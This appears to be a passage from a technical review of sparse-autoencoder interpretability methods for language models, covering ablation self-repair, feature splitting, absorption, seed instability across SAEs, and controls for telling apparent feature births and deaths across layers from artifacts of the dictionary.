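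Some evidence suggests that compensation can happen this quickly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the vectors adjacent layers add to the stream have an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. According to *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), much of this comes from MLPs that damp whatever arrives in the stream, by 10 to 47 percent along a given direction per layer. Suppose an MLP cancels 30 percent of the stream's content along a target's direction. A source that contributes 1.0 to the target's score then also causes the MLP to contribute −0.3. Removing the source removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.7.

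In this example the MLP behaves the same way before and after the removal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. In each of four language models, they identified one or two neurons that account for much of the model's ability to judge whether a statement is true. They then changed the strength of this signal in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later components. For 68 of them, the contribution varied roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. A backup that switches on only after a failure would show no response at first and then a sudden one. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation of self-repair unlikely.

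Applying the same approach to features would mean weakening a predecessor in several steps and recording the target's pre-activation. Using the pre-activation would avoid the jump at the threshold that makes the partial removals in Gemma hard to interpret.

### Effects that come from unnatural vectors

Removing a feature can also make it look like a source when it isn't one, because the altered vector may be unlike any the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions, including replacing vectors with SAE reconstructions, often produce such vectors. This is harmless if the unusual part of the vector doesn't affect the rest of the model. Otherwise it can activate pathways that ordinary text never uses, and the experimenter may mistake the result for the model's normal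 mechanism.

Setting an SAE feature to zero is a milder change than removing a whole sublayer's output because, as Mueller notes, the feature is usually zero anyway. But the resulting combination of features can still be unusual. For example, if a feature for animals is always active when a feature for dogs is, zeroing only the animal feature while the dog feature is active gives a vector that no text would produce.

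Delisle and Tan describe a more specific problem with the very large component that dominates the stream in many models. A TopK SAE often rebuilds this component from several features that also point partly in other directions, and those other parts cancel in the sum. For example, two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 100, sum to (160, 0). Removing the first leaves (80, −60), so the stream now has −60 along the second axis instead of 0. Any target whose encoder overlaps with that axis will change, even though the removed feature was never its source.

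Delisle and Tan found signs of this in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and two other models. Removing only the part of each important feature that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage caused by removing the whole feature. The features that seemed most important also rarely reappeared in an SAE from another training run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match.

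Among the three studies, this problem is most concerning for the smaller Pythia test, which removed stream features from a TopK dictionary. The main Pythia experiment removed features from the MLP output, which Delisle and Tan did not examine. They found that the effect was much weaker in Gemma 2 2B, so it is less of a concern for the results of Laptev and colleagues. It was also largely absent from SAEs trained with ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations, which is the kind Balcells and colleagues used.

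Even without cancellation, the effect of removing a feature depends on how the SAE divides up the vector. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several SAEs on the same layers of image models and paired their features by decoder direction. Li then removed each feature and its partner separately and compared the changes in the model's output. Removing the partner closely reproduced the original feature's effect in 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Removing two features that share a direction has different effects when they fire on different parts of an image or with different strengths. Matching features by cosine similarity in the stream may therefore be a poor way to predict the effect of removing them.

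It is harder to say how often removals activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in language models and developed a test that limits later neurons to their normal ranges and checks whether the intervention still works. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did on a grammar task, but only when the researchers had excluded the directions that normally carry the answer. These interventions were designed to change the model's answer, which is usually more drastic than removing one feature, so such false sources are probably uncommon in the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments. However, the test can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only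 the combination is unusual.

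## Can a change of autoencoder look like the birth of a feature?

Most comparisons across a layer use two SAEs, one trained on the stream before the layer and one on the stream after it. The two SAEs can divide the same content in different ways. If a layer added nothing, the vectors before and after it would be identical, so any feature that seemed to appear or vanish there would be a false birth or a false death caused by the SAEs.

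### Splitting and absorption

Suppose the SAE before the idle layer has one feature for pets, and the SAE after it has one for dogs and one for cats. This is called feature splitting, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses pets to explain how it depends on the number of features the dictionary has room for. In the paper's example, the model has separate directions for pets, dogs and cats, and the pet direction is present whenever either of the others is. An SAE with room for only one of these features learns the pet direction with a little of the dog and cat directions mixed in. With two features, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature fires on all pets. With three, it can learn pets, dogs and cats separately.

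The tests of origin give different results for a split. If the three directions are perpendicular and equally strong, "pet plus dog" has a cosine of 0.87 with the single family feature, so the direction test counts it as inherited. If dogs and cats are equally common, neither narrow feature follows the broad one closely enough to pass the 0.95 cut-off that Balcells and colleagues used, so their method would record one death and two births. The eight-group count can go wrong when the narrow features come first, because the best match for a later pet feature might be the dog feature, which does not activate on the word "cat".

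In absorption, a general feature stays in the dictionary but doesn't fire wherever a more specific feature covers it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) cites a feature for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short", because the SAE has a separate feature for that word. If only the later SAE has this gap, the idle layer seems to remove the general feature on "short". If only the earlier SAE has it, the layer seems to create the feature.

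Training favours both effects because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. Two perpendicular features with an activation of 1 each add 2 to a penalty on the sum of activations. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same vector and adds only √2, or about 1.41. Dorrell proves that under this penalty, the best possible dictionary never contains a feature that fires only when another one does, unless their directions are identical. Such a dictionary therefore can't contain both a labrador feature and a dog feature that fires on all dogs, even if the model represents both. Consistent with this, Dorrell found no such pair among the 3,700 most active features of the res-jb SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

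### Differences in width and sparsity

Peng and colleagues saw a feature stop firing on many words and then fire on them again when only the SAE changed. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For one of the models, they looked in each SAE for the feature that best detects words beginning with "a". In the SAE with 512 features, it fired on 96 percent of the words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features, it fired on only 24 percent, because a separate "ab" feature had taken over most of the rest. With 131,072, it fired on 95 percent.

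The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs to have as many active features per text as the largest ones. An overly strict limit on active features may therefore cause much of the splitting that researchers attribute to width.

A difference in sparsity between two autoencoders can by itself produce false births. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues used for SAE Match, an average token has 59 active features after layer 3 and 125 after layer 4. Even if layer 4 did not change the residual stream, one-to-one matching would leave at least 66 of the 125 without an active match from before the layer, a false birth rate of at least 53 percent. The eight-group count is less affected because several targets can share a match.

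### Which features persist as dictionaries grow?

Peng and colleagues also offer a theory of which features should survive a change of width. They assume that each of the model's vectors is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, one for each underlying concept. They then prove that a near-optimal dictionary of size m recovers every concept i for which

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where p_i is the share of inputs on which the concept is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all concepts beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common concepts and add rarer ones. The proof requires the SAE to allow the right number of active features, and it guarantees only a small part of the dictionary. In simulations with known concepts, SAEs recovered a much larger part.

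The results on the embedding models fit the theory fairly well. Of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73 percent in one model and 69 percent in the other had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary, and more common features were more likely to have one. The other features, roughly 30 percent, had no match in at least one larger dictionary, although the model and the data were the same. Nobody seems to have repeated this test on residual streams, where the percentages could differ.

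Dorrell's conclusion about very wide dictionaries is less hopeful. With unlimited width and a penalty on total activation, the best solution gives every distinct direction in the data its own feature, so splitting never stops. The two theories don't contradict each other, because they assume different training goals. Peng and colleagues cap the number of active features but don't reward an SAE for using fewer, so merging two concepts that already fit under the cap doesn't lower the training loss. Their result therefore applies more naturally to TopK SAEs, and Dorrell's to ReLU SAEs like res-jb.

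### How much do two random starts disagree?

Two SAEs can learn different features even when they have the same width and sparsity and train on the same vectors in the same order. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, two SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two larger ones trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. The share of features without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were added. With nine seeds for the Pythia MLP, about 35 percent of the features in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

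Later estimates vary widely. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) required only a decoder cosine of 0.7 and found 52 to 54 percent agreement in GPT-2 small but 9 to 11 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Its SAEs were trained on only 100 to 150 million tokens, which probably lowered the figures. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the layer 7 residual stream of GPT-2 small, with a billion tokens each. By the same cosine test, an average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never, with few in between.

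The type of SAE strongly affects how consistently features reappear in other SAEs. The table shows results for GPT-2 small at similar sparsity. "Stable" features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and "unstable" ones in at most 5 percent.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

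The ReLU SAEs were stable but had a larger reconstruction error. More training didn't eliminate the instability in the TopK SAEs, since about 8 percent of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The match rate between SAEs trained at the same site with different seeds limits the match rate to expect between adjacent layers. Suppose 60 percent of a layer's features have a match in the next layer's SAE, and 75 percent would have one in a second SAE trained at the same site. Even if the layer changed nothing, 25 percent of the features would have no match, so the model can account for only part of the 40 percent that are unmatched. Dividing 60 by 75 gives a rough persistence rate of 80 percent for the features that SAEs find reliably. For features that SAEs don't find reliably, a missing match is almost no evidence about what the layer did.

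Seed disagreement doesn't easily explain the high turnover that Balcells and colleagues reported. They used ReLU SAEs, the most stable type. Turnover also rises with depth, while the unstable share in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 falls from 22 percent at layer 4 to 8 percent at layer 7 and 3 percent at layer 10. However, a correlation of 0.95 is a different and probably stricter test than a cosine of 0.7. A fair comparison would need the share of features that reach a correlation of 0.95 between two seeds at one site, which nobody seems to have published.

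The trend fits what Cho, Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, where early layers had few close decoder matches. Gerasimov and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind SAE Match and the eight-group count, also report that stable features are much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer. But instability across seeds can't explain all the failed matches in early layers. In Gemma 2 2B, only 4 percent of features at layer 7 were unstable, yet SAE Match found few pairs with the same meaning there.

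Unstable features distort counts of activations less than counts of features, because they fire less often. In the main GPT-2 experiment, they fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable features. They made up about 10 percent of the dictionary but only about 5 percent of all activations. Most responded to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions.

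An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds span nearly the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. For example, one SAE might describe a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so with a cut-off of 0.7, we would count three deaths and three births even though the space is the same. They reproduced this effect with artificial data. Concepts with their own dimensions reappeared almost every time, while 20 concepts that shared two dimensions reappeared only about 25 percent of the time.

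Starting weights can also make features look inherited when they aren't. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports, from correspondence with the Gemma Scope team, that every SAE in that suite started from the same seed. This probably helped SAE Match pair features across layers. A feature that training hardly changes could have the same direction in two dictionaries without representing anything in the stream. The effect must be limited, because Balagansky and colleagues got large errors when they paired features by their position in the dictionary. But the shared seed could still have favoured stream and MLP matches over attention matches in the eight-group count for Gemma, if the separately trained attention SAEs started from different weights.

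### Features hidden in the reconstruction error

An SAE can also miss a feature altogether and leave it in the reconstruction error. Dorrell shows that under a penalty on total activation, a very wide dictionary doesn't encode a vector that lies within a certain distance of the SAE's constant offset. The strength of the penalty determines this distance, which is about 2.3 for the penalty used in the layer 8 SAE in res-jb. If a vector differs from the offset only by a concept that contributes 2.5, the concept's feature fires weakly, at 0.2. The res-jb training procedure makes the penalty proportional to the length of the vectors, so if the vectors are 20 percent longer at the next layer, the distance rises to about 2.8. The feature then doesn't fire at that layer, even if the concept still contributes 2.5.

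Balcells and colleagues tested whether features in GPT-2 small seem to disappear only because the next SAE missed them. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and selected tokens on which a feature was active but had no counterpart in the next SAE. They then projected that SAE's reconstruction error onto the missing feature's decoder direction. If the SAE had missed the feature, the projection should have grown with the feature's activation. They saw no evidence of this and suggest that the features may have split or merged.

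The check is useful but covers only some of the ways a feature can seem to disappear. A feature counted as having disappeared if its necessity was below 0.4 for every feature in the next dictionary. A pet feature that splits into dog and cat features doesn't count, because it is active whenever the later dog feature is. But a dog feature that merges into a broader pet feature can count, because it is inactive on most other pets. The later SAE would then reproduce much of the dog content through the pet feature and leave little in the error. Projecting the whole stream, not just the error, onto the missing feature's direction would show whether the content was still there.

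Detecting a false birth requires the opposite check, which is to look for the new feature in the earlier SAE's error. Some evidence comes from a study of how Gemma 2 2B chooses the right verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which traced the influence of both Gemma Scope features and each SAE's reconstruction error. At the last word, the error after layer 17 strongly influenced a feature for plural subjects after layer 18. This feature was the most important up to that point, and the influence of the errors dropped sharply after layer 18. The SAE after layer 17 may therefore have missed information about the subject that the next SAE represented as a feature.

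In the same project, removing the residual-stream errors destroyed the model's performance on this task, and putting back a small group of features from the middle and later layers fully restored it. The researchers suggest that the errors contain partly built features spread over several layers. They call their results preliminary, and their attempts to read specific concepts from the errors were inconclusive.

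The contribution test can also reveal a source that is in the earlier stream but missing from its SAE's dictionary. This is the case if most of the target's score comes from the part of the stream that the SAE fails to reproduce.

### Using one SAE at several layers

Dorrell avoided changing dictionaries by running the same layer 8 SAE on GPT-2 small's residual stream at other layers. In res-jb's numbering, the result for layer 9 describes the stream just after layer 8.

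| Stream before layer | Unexplained variance | Pairs where one feature fires only with the other |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (trained here) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

One layer later, the SAE still explains 75 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent where it was trained. By this measure, the old dictionary can still describe most of the content, even though Balcells and colleagues found high turnover from one dictionary to the next. Some of that turnover may therefore come from the change of dictionary. Both results could also be right, because explained variance depends mostly on strong, common features, and many rare features could vanish without changing it much.

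The method fails two layers later, where unexplained variance is above 1, meaning the reconstruction is worse than using the average vector every time. One feature that fires on 1 to 3 percent of tokens at layer 8 fires on 84 to 99 percent at layer 10. A researcher who looked only at activations might conclude that the model had started to use this feature almost everywhere, when the SAE had stopped working. Anyone who uses one SAE at several layers should therefore report its reconstruction error at each layer.

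### Controls that separate the two explanations

Researchers can imitate a layer that does nothing by training two SAEs with different seeds on the same residual stream activations and running the whole origin analysis between them. Every birth or death in this comparison is false, so the rate of false births and deaths gives a baseline for real layers.

Training SAEs with several seeds on each side of a layer also helps researchers judge whether an individual feature is new. Suppose an SAE has a 75 percent chance of finding a feature that is present. One SAE trained before the layer would miss it 25 percent of the time, but five would all miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. If nearly every SAE after the layer finds the feature and none before it does, the layer probably changed something. The test doesn't work for unstable features. If an SAE has only a 5 percent chance of finding a feature,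 all five miss it 77 percent of the time.

A less demanding option is to combine several SAEs trained from different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled their features, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed the stream almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. Building such a dictionary on each side of a layer should reduce false turnover.

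Using the same dictionary before and after a layer removes differences in seed, splitting and absorption, because identical vectors always produce identical activations. The dictionary should ideally be trained on a mixture of vectors from both sides, so that neither is out of distribution, and it should use fixed thresholds rather than TopK. The multi-layer SAE extends the idea of a shared dictionary to the whole model.

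If a comparison still needs two dictionaries, they should match in width and sparsity, which is possible with Gemma Scope because it offers SAEs at a range of sparsity levels. But an equal L0 isn't always the right choice. If a layer really adds ten concepts to an average token, a later SAE limited to as many active features as the earlier one has to drop or merge some concepts. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison at several sparsity levels and be suspicious of births that occur at only one.

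The controls are most informative when researchers apply them to the same target feature. If no earlier dictionary contains a match, but the target's own SAE already activates it when run on the earlier stream, the change of dictionary probably explains its apparent birth. The layer probably created the feature if it is inactive on the earlier stream, its score rises well above the threshold after the layer, and most SAEs trained on the later stream with other seeds also find it.
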